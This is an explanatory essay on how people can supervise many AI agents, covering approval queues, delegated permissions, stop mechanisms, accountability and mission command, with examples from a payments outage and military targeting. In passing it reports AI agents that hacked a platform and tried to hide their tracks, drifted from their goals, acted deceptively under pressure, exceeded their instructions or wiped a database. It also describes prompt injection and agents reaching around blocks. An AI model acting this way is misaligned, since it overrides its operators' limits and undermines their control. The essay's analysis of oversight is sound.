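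False alarms can easily undo this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when most actions are harmless, false alarms determine whether the queue stays usable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast automated filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which at the payments company would mean about 510 needless requests an hour. Adding a slower check reduced this to 0.4%, or about 24 an hour, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a test with only 52 dangerous actions.

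When the check blocks something in Claude Code, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Letting the agent find another route saves the user's attention, but an agent that keeps looking for one can go beyond its task while staying within its permissions, a problem that *Let the Agent Do It?* also describes.

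About a quarter of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague request or get missing access, and a better briefing could have prevented many of those. When an agent does need to ask, it should say what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it. "Run this script?" is almost impossible to judge, whereas "Restart the main database? This may erase the last 40 payments, and we can't recover them" takes a few seconds to read and makes the risk obvious.

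### Batching and triage

Batching means grouping related requests so that a person can judge them together. Users seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission, although plans probably also give them more to disagree with. But the first request in a batch has to wait for the last, so urgent requests shouldn't be batched.

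Batching works best when many agents are asking the same question. Waymo's assistants could, in principle, have given the whole fleet one instruction about dark traffic lights, and the company's later update does something close to that. At the payments company, one answer could settle 40 requests caused by the same fault, but if that answer were wrong, 40 agents would act on it.

Triage changes the order of the queue without making it shorter. If 10 of the 80 requests an hour are urgent and go to the front, they wait just over a minute on average, even while the backlog behind them keeps growing. This is better than letting the database agent's threshold rise to 21%, because the riskiest decisions still reach a person. But the requests have to be labeled correctly, so it would be safer to set priority by type of action, such as deleting payment data, than to let each agent mark its own requests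 as urgent.

### Reserve staff

If a second person joins when requests double to 80 an hour, and both answer from one shared queue, the average wait drops to 48 seconds, which is shorter than before the fault. If each person has a separate queue of 40 requests an hour, the average wait is 2 minutes, because one person can be idle while the other is overloaded. The payments company should therefore pool its routine requests, even if only the database specialist can answer the difficult ones.

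A deputy who is called in to help the commander answer agents' requests has to arrive before the backlog is large, because someone who has been busy elsewhere needs time to catch up. A rule such as "call the deputy when ten requests are waiting" is better than relying on an overloaded commander to ask for help. In a company of six people, the deputy will also leave another job undone.

Rested staff may also make better decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend shifts, breaks and rotation because long periods of supervising agents wear down the judgement the work requires. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and relieving anyone who misses them. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they help with AI agents.

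### What to do while waiting

An agent also needs a safe default action when nobody answers. *SARC* treats an action as refused if nobody can respond while the action could still be undone. This works well when doing nothing is safe. Similarly, several driverless car companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach an assistant quickly enough, according to Senator Markey's office. But in San Francisco many cars stopped in traffic lanes, where they endangered people and blocked traffic. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard that would rule out such stops.

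Software agents can block one another in a similar way. An agent that pauses halfway through a change may keep a database locked, so that other agents stop and send requests of their own. The agent should finish or reverse the change and release the lock before it waits for an answer. It can then work on something that doesn't depend on that answer.

Waiting for permission is sometimes more dangerous than acting. If a disk is about to fill up, an agent that stops to ask may let the whole payment system fail. The company could authorise the agent in advance to take one limited, reversible step, such as moving old logs to another disk, and then report it. This gives a person more time to make the larger decision.

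## Who may give an agent orders, who can stop it and who answers for it?

An agent that may sometimes act without asking must be able to identify whose permission counts. Under unity of command, a firefighter takes assignments from one supervisor. An AI agent at the payments company cannot follow that rule literally, because it gets instructions from the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed it, the engineer using it, the orchestrator that gave it a task, and sometimes the documents it reads.

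In a slightly weaker version, tasks come from one superior but limits may come from several. Fire crews already work this way, since a firefighter also has to obey the law, the home department's rules and a safety officer's order to stop. Tasks from different superiors can conflict, as when one orders an agent to restart a database and another orders it to keep the database running. But an agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once, if necessary by doing nothing.

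| Source of the instruction | What it may do | Example from the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Set limits that nobody else can lift | Never break into another company's systems |
| Employer | Add limits and decide who may assign tasks | Never delete payment records |
| Supervising engineer | Assign tasks within those limits | Find out why transactions are failing |
| Orchestrator | Pass on part of its own task | Read the logs from 9:00 to 9:30 |
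| Document, web page or another group's agent | Supply information only | A log entry that reads "restart the database" |

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks instructions in a similar way. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code takes precedence over a user's preferences, that neither users nor the companies deploying a model can override the code's red lines, and that models should resist attempts to change the rules through web pages or other outside content.

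Authority is harder to judge when instructions come from documents. If the operations lead tells an agent to follow the company's recovery manual, the manual's steps become the lead's orders. If the manual links to a web page with further commands, the lead probably hasn't approved those. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Prompt injection can still deceive agents, so the company also has to limit what a deceived agent could do.

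### Two engineers and one orchestrator

By half past nine, the database specialist has told one orchestrator to leave the main database alone, and the operations lead has told it to do whatever it takes to get payments moving. Restarting the database looks like the quickest way to do that.

The orchestrator could follow the most recent order, but then the two engineers could keep cancelling each other's instructions without knowing it. Seniority doesn't help, because both report to the commander. Giving any prohibition priority is safer, but it lets one person block the response indefinitely, much as the police chief did in Uvalde.

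It's better to start by establishing which engineer is the orchestrator's superior. If it is the specialist, the operations lead has only made a request, and the orchestrator should tell both engineers that it is waiting. If it is the operations lead, the specialist can't assign the orchestrator tasks, but the specialist's objection is still a warning. The restart was worth doing without asking only if the chance of a mistake was below about 3%, and an objection from the person who knows the database best almost certainly puts it above that. In both cases, the orchestrator should hold off on the restart and refer the conflict to the commander, the lowest-ranking person with authority over both engineers.

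While it waits, the orchestrator can ask the specialist whether copying the latest payments would count as leaving the database alone. If the specialist agrees to the copy, a bad restart would be far easier to fix, which would resolve most of the disagreement. The commander should explain the decision to both engineers and the orchestrator, which then has to correct any subagents it has already sent to do "whatever it takes". A more precise order might have prevented the conflict, though detailed orders have their own problems.

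This works only if somebody notices the conflict. If the engineers had spoken to two different orchestrators, neither would have received conflicting orders, and one might have restarted the database while the other was writing to it. To catch such conflicts, the company also needs one owner for each critical system, who must approve every change to it no matter which agent asks for it.

### Permissions should shrink on the way down

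An agent can only pass on authority that it has. At each step the giver chooses what to allow, and the receiver gets the part of it that the giver also holds. If *P*₀ is what the engineer may do and *P*₁ to *P*ₖ are the permissions granted at each later step, the last agent in the chain may do only what appears in all of them:

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₖ

Suppose a database specialist is allowed to read, restart and delete two databases. The specialist lets an orchestrator read and restart both until eleven o'clock, and the orchestrator lets a subagent read one of them until ten. If the orchestrator tries to give the subagent permission to delete, the software should refuse, because the orchestrator never had that permission.

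Letting every subagent use its parent's password is convenient, but it spreads permissions. If two orchestrators can change the live system and each shares its access with five subagents, 12 agents can change it when two might have been enough.

Narrowing permissions leaves gaps even when the software enforces it. If an orchestrator may refund up to $10,000 and gives each of its five subagents the same limit, they can refund $50,000 between them, so they need to draw on one shared allowance. A subagent that isn't allowed to restart a database may also persuade an orchestrator with that permission to do it, a problem security engineers call the confused deputy. The orchestrator therefore has to check whether a request serves the task, as well as whether it has the power to grant it. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, for example if one subagent reads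 card numbers and passes them to another that sends emails.

Each handover of authority should leave a record that the agents can't edit. A useful entry might read:

> 9:32. The database specialist allows orchestrator 4 to read the main payments database and restart it once, before 10:30, to test whether a stuck connection is causing the failures. Orchestrator 4 may let its subagents read the database but not restart it. Questions go to the database specialist.

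The entry should also identify the rule that gives the specialist this power. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that a system authorised it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't show who is legally responsible or whether the authority was validly granted. For instance, an engineer might have the password needed to approve refunds even though company policy leaves refunds to the finance department.

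### Google DeepMind's framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, tries to fit these pieces into one framework. It distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it up, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which makes someone accountable for the outcome. The right arrangement depends on features of the task, such as how serious a failure would be, whether it would be reversible, and how easy the result is to check.

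Under what the framework calls "contract-first decomposition", an agent delegates a task only if it will be able to check the result precisely. Otherwise, it keeps dividing the task until it can. "Fix the outage" is too broad, but "find the minute when failures first passed 1%" is easy to check. The agreement also sets how often the subagent reports and whether it may delegate parts of the work. If the subagent slows down, overspends, fails a check or stops responding, the delegator can replace it partway through. Some decisions, such as whether a restart is worth the risk, can't be reduced to small, checkable tasks.

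The framework borrows the idea of an authority gradient from research on aviation and medicine. An authority gradient is a difference in standing that can keep a subordinate from objecting to a superior. The superior may also overestimate what the subordinate knows and give an instruction that is too brief. Both problems could affect AI agents. A capable orchestrator may overestimate a simpler subagent, and the subagent may carry out a bad order without comment because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

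The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the gradient. It says irreversible tasks need a steeper one, but objections from below are worth most on those tasks. It probably means that superiors should keep tighter control, which is compatible with making objections easier. At the payments company, no agent should be able to restart the main database without the specialist's approval, but the most junior subagent should be able to report that last night's backup is incomplete.

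In management theory, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they follow without thinking them over. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, safety training and system instructions define this zone for current models, which comply as long as a request doesn't break a firm rule. This compliance becomes dangerous in a long chain of delegation. For example, a commander might ask for less load on the main database. An orchestrator turns this into "pause non-essential queries", and a subagent pauses the fraud checks, which make the most queries. As a result, the company starts accepting stolen cards even though nobody broke a rule.

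The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent should notice when a permitted order is ambiguous enough in context to challenge or refer to a person. But referrals lengthen waits. If each of the 60 agents receives ten orders an hour and refers 2% of them to a person, that adds 12 requests an hour to the 40 that one person was already answering in a calm hour. The average wait rises from 2 minutes to 6.5, according to the queueing formula.

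The benefit may also be smaller than it seems. If each of three agents in a chain has a 10% chance of noticing a bad order, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will notice it. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the figure could be much closer to 10%.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework that nobody has tested as a working system. Its lessons from human organisations are plausible guesses when applied to agents. Some parts would also be little help in an outage. For example, it proposes markets in which agents bid for tasks and pay automatic penalties for breaking a contract, but a penalty would have little effect on a subagent that exists for only five minutes.

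### Who can stop the agents?

More people should be able to stop an agent than to direct it. ICS already lets its safety officer stop unsafe work that other people direct. At the payments company, all six people should be able to pause any agent they see doing something dangerous, but only its supervisor or the commander should be able to restart it. Mistakenly pausing one log reader would do very little harm. Pausing all 60 agents could prolong the outage, which costs $500 a minute, and an attacker might want that, so it makes sense to reserve that power for the commander and a deputy.

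Microsoft's draft code would build acceptance of such orders into its models, which could never resist correction or shutdown and would have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). These rules are meant to address agents that go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. An agent that restored payments by evading a stop order would have failed, however good the result. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters the discussion was urgent because a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks.

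Gibson reports that the draft also requires any agent receiving delegated work to operate under at least the same limits as the agent delegating it, and to honour shutdown instructions. This is the right rule, because an agent could otherwise escape a limit by delegating work to an agent without it. But the shutdown instructions must come from "authorised people", and each company will have to decide who they are before an emergency.

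Nobody knows yet how well models trained on the code would follow it. Microsoft had not used the code in training when it published the draft, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The company planned to revise it in late 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. The code applies only to Microsoft's own models, so if one of them gives work to another developer's agent, something else has to ensure that the other agent will stop.

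### Does a stop reach the subagents?

If the commander sends a stop order through an orchestrator that has crashed, its five subagents may never receive the order and carry on working, however obedient they are. An orchestrator may also create a subagent just after the software has listed the agents to stop, so the new one isn't on the list. The company should therefore first block the creation of new agents, then stop the existing ones directly, and then check that none is still acting.

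Software outside the agents should also be able to withdraw their access, so that stopping them doesn't depend on their cooperation. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine it from separate hardware if it tries to leave. A simpler safeguard is to make permissions expire. If each agent's access lasts two minutes unless a central system renews it, a forgotten subagent can act for at most two more minutes. But if the central system failed, all 60 agents would lose access at once, perhaps in the middle of a change.

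The company therefore needs two kinds of stop. In an orderly stop, each agent finishes or reverses its current step before it halts. An immediate stop ends access at once, for cases where the current step is itself the danger. Suppose an immediate stop comes after an agent has charged a customer's card but before it has recorded the sale. Repeating the step could charge the customer twice, and abandoning it could leave the shop unpaid. If each payment has a unique number, the system can check what happened and safely complete or refund the payment.

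The software should also list the interrupted changes, and the commander should make a named person responsible for each one before restarting the agents. The company answers to the customer for the money in the half-finished payment, whoever pressed the button.

### Who answers for what nobody could watch?

Suppose the restart goes ahead and erases the last 40 payments. Investigators find that the operations lead, who was working through a long queue, looked at the request for four seconds before approving it. They could easily stop there and blame the lead.

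When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew in control.

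An approval button can give a person control over the agents, but it can just as easily make that person a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power over. Investigators should ask whether a careful person in the same position would have had enough time, information and power to prevent the harm. It would be unfair to blame a commander for missing one line when they could read only a fiftieth of the agents' output. Investigators could instead ask who decided that one person could supervise so many agents.

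*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that responsibility should rest largely on what people do before an agent starts. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards is too late to prevent some harms. The person in charge should therefore write down the rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect the results, and revise the rules for next time. That person must answer for what the agent does even if they weren't at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Answering here means explaining and justifying oneself to others, which is different from being guilty.

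This is persuasive for a planned deployment but harder to apply in an outage. If the communications lead takes over eight agents at ten past nine, someone else has already written the agents' rules. Making the lead answer for those rules would recreate the crumple zone. By Baum and colleagues' reasoning, whoever had the opportunity to write better rules should answer for them.

They also divide failures into four kinds, which could help the company's investigators. In a failure of specification, nobody wrote a rule against restarts that lose payments. In a failure of translation, the rule was to "protect customer data", but whoever configured the software applied it only to names and addresses. In a failure of compliance, the agent broke a clear rule, and the developer may have to explain why. In a failure of inspection, nobody read last week's logs, which showed an agent making the same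 mistake on the test system.

When several people supervise the same agents, each may assume that another is watching, so two engineers sharing an agent can be less safe than one. The company should make one person responsible for each agent at any moment and record who made each important decision. For the lost payments, the specialist would answer for the permissions, the operations lead for the order and the approval, and the commander for the response as a whole. These responsibilities overlap and need not add up to 100%.

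### Liability, and law built into the agents

Courts haven't let companies blame their software. In a Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a company can't escape liability just because it failed to predict exactly what an agent would do. Agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a company that deploys them should expect harm of that general kind. Developers may also be held responsible. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 will test whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

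It is still unsettled whether a company should be strictly liable for its agents, meaning liable even if it took reasonable care, and whether whoever is responsible for an orchestrator should also be liable for its whole swarm. Under strict liability, a shop that loses money wouldn't have to prove which of six people or 60 agents was careless. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless there are better tools for managing and insuring the risk. That objection may be weaker than it sounds, because a group of agents perhaps shouldn't have access to a payment system if nobody can estimate the damage it might do.

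Their own proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would build legal limits into the agents' operation. A registry would tie each agent to one or more identified people or companies. A legal document that software can read would govern what the agent may do, and the system would check the agent's actions against it as they happen. The document could also bring in the laws that apply to a particular act at the time. For the payments company, the document might allow refunds of up to $500 and require a named manager's approval for larger ones.

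Software can easily check a refund against a $500 limit, but it has much more difficulty checking whether someone took reasonable care, a question courts can spend days on. If the software gets the answer wrong, the company also has to establish who answers for the software. The proposal lists its threat model and empirical validation among the open questions, so for now the case for it rests on argument. Even without new law, a company can apply part of the proposal by refusing to run an agent unless the record names the person who answers for it.

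### Changing commanders while the agents keep working

A long outage lasts longer than the shifts of the people working on it. In firefighting, the crews may change shifts when the commander does. The 60 agents don't tire, so they keep working under the old commander's orders while the new one is briefed. At 100 actions an hour each, they take 1,000 actions during a ten-minute briefing, and by Anthropic's estimate for ordinary use, about eight of those are irreversible. The commander should therefore pause irreversible work during the briefing, unless stopping it would be more dangerous.

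The briefing should cover the current plan, requests still waiting for an answer, half-finished changes, and unresolved disagreements such as the one about the database. It should also list the orders still in force and the reasons for them. "Don't restart the main database" may be right at half past nine but pointless at noon, once the backup has finished, and a new commander who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether the order still applies. An agent replacing another partway through a task needs the same information, since it may otherwise repeat a payment or undo a repair.

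Temporary permissions should lapse at the handover unless the new commander renews them. This makes somebody reconsider each one and prevents agents from acting on authority that nobody remembers granting. With 60 agents, the new commander will need to renew most permissions by group and review individually only those held by the dozen agents that can change the live system.

Everyone should know the exact moment when command passes. Cole's fire chief gave orders before taking command, which shows how easily that moment can become unclear. The new commander should say aloud that they have command, and the software should transfer the right to direct the agents at the same moment, so that the agents never have two commanders. Both commanders can hold the right to stop the agents during the handover. Before the old commander leaves, the new one should pause a harmless agent to make sure the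 control works.

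## Should AI agents be given detailed orders or only the aim?

An AI agent should usually get the aim and a short list of things it must never do, but it should get detailed orders for work that nobody can undo. When the operations lead told an orchestrator to do "whatever it takes" to get payments moving, the order had an aim but no limits. "Restart server 3, then report the error rate" has steps but no aim, so it's useless if server 3 turns out to be healthy.

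Armies have argued about this choice for two centuries. Under detailed command, the commander decides both what a job should achieve and how subordinates do it. Under mission command, the commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose the method.

### Why armies adopted mission command

Mission command grew out of Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers spent the following decades looking for a better way to direct large armies over wide battlefields. According to *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who kept intervening would make subordinates less effective and take on more work than he could finish.

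Under the US Army's 1905 regulations, an order that would take a long time to arrive should stress the aim and leave open the means, because the situation might change before it arrived. The same rule applied when the commander couldn't foresee the circumstances.

Orders reach AI agents instantly, but the person giving them is slow. In a calm hour at the payments company, a request waits about three minutes for an answer, and the 60 agents take about 300 actions in that time. An agent reading the logs has probably also seen more of the fault than the commander has. So the old reasons for mission command apply to agents, although a commander can pause agents but not an enemy.

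An order can leave the method open and still be specific. The commander's intent covers the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should exist at the end, in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and push deep into enemy territory. He left the plan to Sherman but asked to see it as early as possible. Sherman sent it within a week, so Grant could check that they both meant the same thing.

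Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, act within the commander's intent, and report when they can. When high winds scattered American paratroopers over Sicily in 1943, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found without waiting to regroup. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

The manual's examples are ones that worked, but practice is messier. General Townsend, quoted by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, said many people in the Army find mission command "confusing or insincere", partly because what happens can differ so much from the doctrine.

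### Do AI agents meet the requirements?

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. A commander can supply the intent and the orders by writing them well, but most of the others depend at least partly on the subordinates.

Soldiers demonstrate competence through years of training, but agents have to do so mostly through tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, gives reasons to doubt how much those tests prove. It draws 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

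| What testers assume | Why it may be false for AI agents |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into types and test a sample | Agents put together new sequences of actions as they work |
| They know what information the system will receive | Agents choose what to look up |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | People or orchestrators can add tools and subagents later |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small early differences grow over many steps |
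| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | An agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents can reorder their own priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents give one another inputs that nobody tested |
| A person can understand the system and step in | The person may have too little time and an outdated picture |

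In one experiment cited in the paper, an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. Testing models separately can therefore badly understate the risk of using them together. However, the paper mostly infers these weaknesses from how agents work rather than measuring them in military systems. It also relies on public documents, and classified testing may be better.

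Trust is harder to transfer to agents than competence is. A commander who has worked with a captain for years can expect much the same behavior tomorrow. An agent with a long memory may behave differently next week, and so may one running a new version of the model. The company should therefore treat its trust as temporary and retest the agents from time to time. It could also keep a frozen copy of each agent as tested, give the copy some of the live work, and see where its behavior differs from the current agent's.

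People develop a shared understanding through schools, doctrine and a common language. Copies of one model already have something like this because they tend to read the same words in the same way, but they may also misread them together. Suppose each of 60 agents has a 5% chance of misreading an order. If their mistakes are independent, an average of three agents will misread each order. If they always make the same mistake, the average is still three, but all 60 will misread about one order in 20 and none will misread the others. A company can recover from three mistakes far more easily than from 60 at once.

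Finally, mission command depends on subordinates who are willing to report. Software can force agents to report, so the hard part is getting them to recognise what they should report. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually had evidence of the error but carried on.

The Army also encourages subordinates to announce what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander forbids it. This would suit an agent doing reversible work, because it wouldn't have to wait for approval. It's dangerous when the work can't be undone, since an overloaded commander's silence would count as permission.

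### Initiative or insubordination?

Suppose an orchestrator stops investigating card payments and moves its subagents to failed log-ins. The commander can't tell from the change alone whether the orchestrator has discovered that the log-in fault is causing the payment fault or has misunderstood the aim.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a military version of this problem in an imaginary scenario called "Initiative or insubordination". A system coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It can make the same change in response to new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent. Each change gives new tasks to the units below, so a misreading spreads to them.

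Research cited in the paper found that agents can gradually drift from an assigned goal under pressure or over a long run. In another set of tests, many leading models under pressure to get results broke their constraints or acted deceptively over several steps. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to go further than intended.

The company could copy Grant and have each orchestrator send back the aim and its plan before it starts. This catches an early misreading but not later drift, so an orchestrator that changes priorities should also report the fact that prompted the change. An engineer can check a fact such as "Log-ins began failing a minute before card payments." A justification such as "This better serves the commander's intent" is nearly worthless, because an orchestrator that had misread the intent could write the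 same sentence.

Mission command's preference for action over hesitation seems wrong for agents. In 1941, US Army regulations held that inaction deserved harsher censure than an error of judgement. Under the current manual, subordinates who are unsure whether to ask or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent. Turan's weighting for programming agents instead counted a harmful action as 50 times worse than a needless question. Armies have good reason to fear hesitation, because an enemy will exploit it. But for the company, hesitating during an outage costs a fixed $500 a minute, and a bad restart costs as much as 100 minutes of outage.

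### Agent Network and the rubber stamp

In June 2026, the US military announced a programme that uses agents to advise commanders. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and the southern Americas. The programme builds on work by two companies, Palantir and Lumbra.

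Officially, Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders stay in charge of every decision. The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight. Control is much tighter than under mission command, which lets subordinates act on their own decisions. But agents that choose which sources to search also influence which options a commander sees. The announcement doesn't specify how many options a commander will receive or how long the commander will have to consider each one.

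In Defense One (2026), someone who had seen such systems compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon warned of a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". This person cited a private company whose agent had wiped a live production database, which is close to what the payments company fears.

In the testing paper's scenario "When approval becomes a rubber stamp", an imaginary system keeps proposing new assignments for military units. Officers must judge the proposals as fast as the system produces them, however few officers there are, and they have the least time when the fighting is most intense. As with reviews of agents' code, a rising approval rate could mean that the system has become more reliable or just that officers have fallen into a habit of approving. If they approve almost everything, the system is effectively making the decisions.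 The paper recommends recording which proposals officers reject, and why.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven combines data and helps people make decisions. Officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

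A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds across all the teams involved. Each decision could have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and can prepare targets before a war. If 100 teams had split the work equally that day, each would have had 2 hours and 24 minutes per target. Judging the quality of oversight requires knowing how long people examined each target and what they checked.

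On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. KEYT gives an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. American forces reportedly thought they were hitting a naval base.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a preliminary finding that US Central Command used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Accounts differ more over the role of AI, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Public information showed a school at the site, but reviewers working from old records would have had little reason to doubt that the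 site was military.

Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators also blamed excessive use of Maven, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when he spoke in October. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

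These accounts are partly compatible. Software can recommend a site because a record is wrong, and a person can approve it because the recommendation looks routine. Human approval would then have added little, because the reviewer relied on the same bad record.

Better orders, whether detailed or limited to the aim, wouldn't have fixed the record either, but a firm rule against striking any site without a recent check might have helped. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope automated comparisons with public maps could flag such errors for a person to review. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The payments company could similarly forbid its agents to rely on any backup without checking when it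 was completed.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, but that the systems don't address whether more strikes will bring victory. Under mission command, an order states its purpose to prevent this problem, but people using software like Maven still have to ask whether the targets serve that purpose.

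### The case for aims and firm prohibitions

At the payments company, an order to an orchestrator might read:

> Get card payments working by 11:00 so that shops can trade. Failures must stay below 1% for ten minutes, and we must not lose any payment already made. Never delete payment data or turn off the fraud checks. Ask the database specialist before changing a live system.

With this order, an orchestrator that finds nothing wrong with server 3 can look elsewhere without asking. The order also makes clear that getting payments through by accepting stolen cards doesn't count as success. It is longer than a bare aim because subagents tend to misread very short instructions.

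Software can also enforce prohibitions better than aims, because it can block an action that would delete payment data but can't easily check whether an action helps shops to trade. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* likewise finds that testers can't justify broad claims about how a system will behave, but may be able to justify narrower ones, such as that it checks dangerous actions against explicit rules before taking them.

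Writing the rules is the hard part. In another of the paper's scenarios, a system proposes to reassign a maintenance unit and a unit protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A rule about reassignments would treat the two proposals alike. The rule "Agents may restart servers" has the same flaw if it covers both an idle test machine and the main database. A rule has to specify what the action affects and when.

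A list of prohibitions covers only the dangers that someone foresaw. For the most sensitive systems, it is safer to allow only a few named steps, which amounts to giving a detailed order.

### The case for detailed orders when nobody can undo the action

Freedom to choose a method is most useful when a subordinate whose first attempt fails can try something else. An agent that wipes out the last few payments can't try again. Armies tighten control as the risk grows or the timing becomes more critical. In an air assault, for example, the U.S. Army wants precise coordination for the flight and landing but less detail for the fighting on the ground. There are also some decisions that commanders can't delegate.

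For the main database, the specialist might order an agent to copy the last hour's payments, check that the copy matches the original, and then restart the database once, before 9:45. If the copy doesn't match, the agent must leave the database running and call the specialist. This order removes most of the agent's discretion over the dangerous step, and the specialist can check it before the agent acts.

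If a detailed order takes three minutes to write, one person can write 20 an hour, so each of 60 agents would get a new order every three hours. But if the three specialists write orders only for the dozen agents that can change the live system, each of those agents can get one every 12 minutes. The specialists could go faster by preparing common procedures before an outage, like the plays that commanders used to direct robot swarms.

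Detailed orders also go out of date, which is why the restart order has a deadline and a condition. If a different fault appears at 9:40, the agent shouldn't restart the database, even if the deadline is still five minutes away. A soldier whose orders no longer make sense may improvise within the commander's intent, but an agent about to do something irreversible should stop and ask.

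## Can AI agents supervise other AI agents for a human commander?

AI agents can already divide up work for other agents and spot many of their mistakes, but nobody has shown that a human commander stays in control of a group supervised this way. In particular, AI supervisors can overlook the same mistakes as the agents they check, and the summaries that reach the commander can leave out bad news.

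### Fewer agents, more people or AI supervisors

The payments company's people can't watch all 60 agents. One person who checks carefully can supervise about 6.6 agents that each work alone for an hour, so the commander's five colleagues can supervise about 33. The company can switch off the other 27, find five more people, or put AI supervisors between the people and the agents.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues for using fewer agents. Davenport thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and wants the law to ban large swarms. One example is a group of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem. If each person supervised 6.6 agents, that group would need about 1,500 supervisors.

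The payments company may well be better off with fewer agents. Switching off the last 27 costs nothing if they are reading logs that nobody needs, but it costs $5,000 if they would have ended the outage ten minutes sooner. The company could hardly find five more engineers during an outage.

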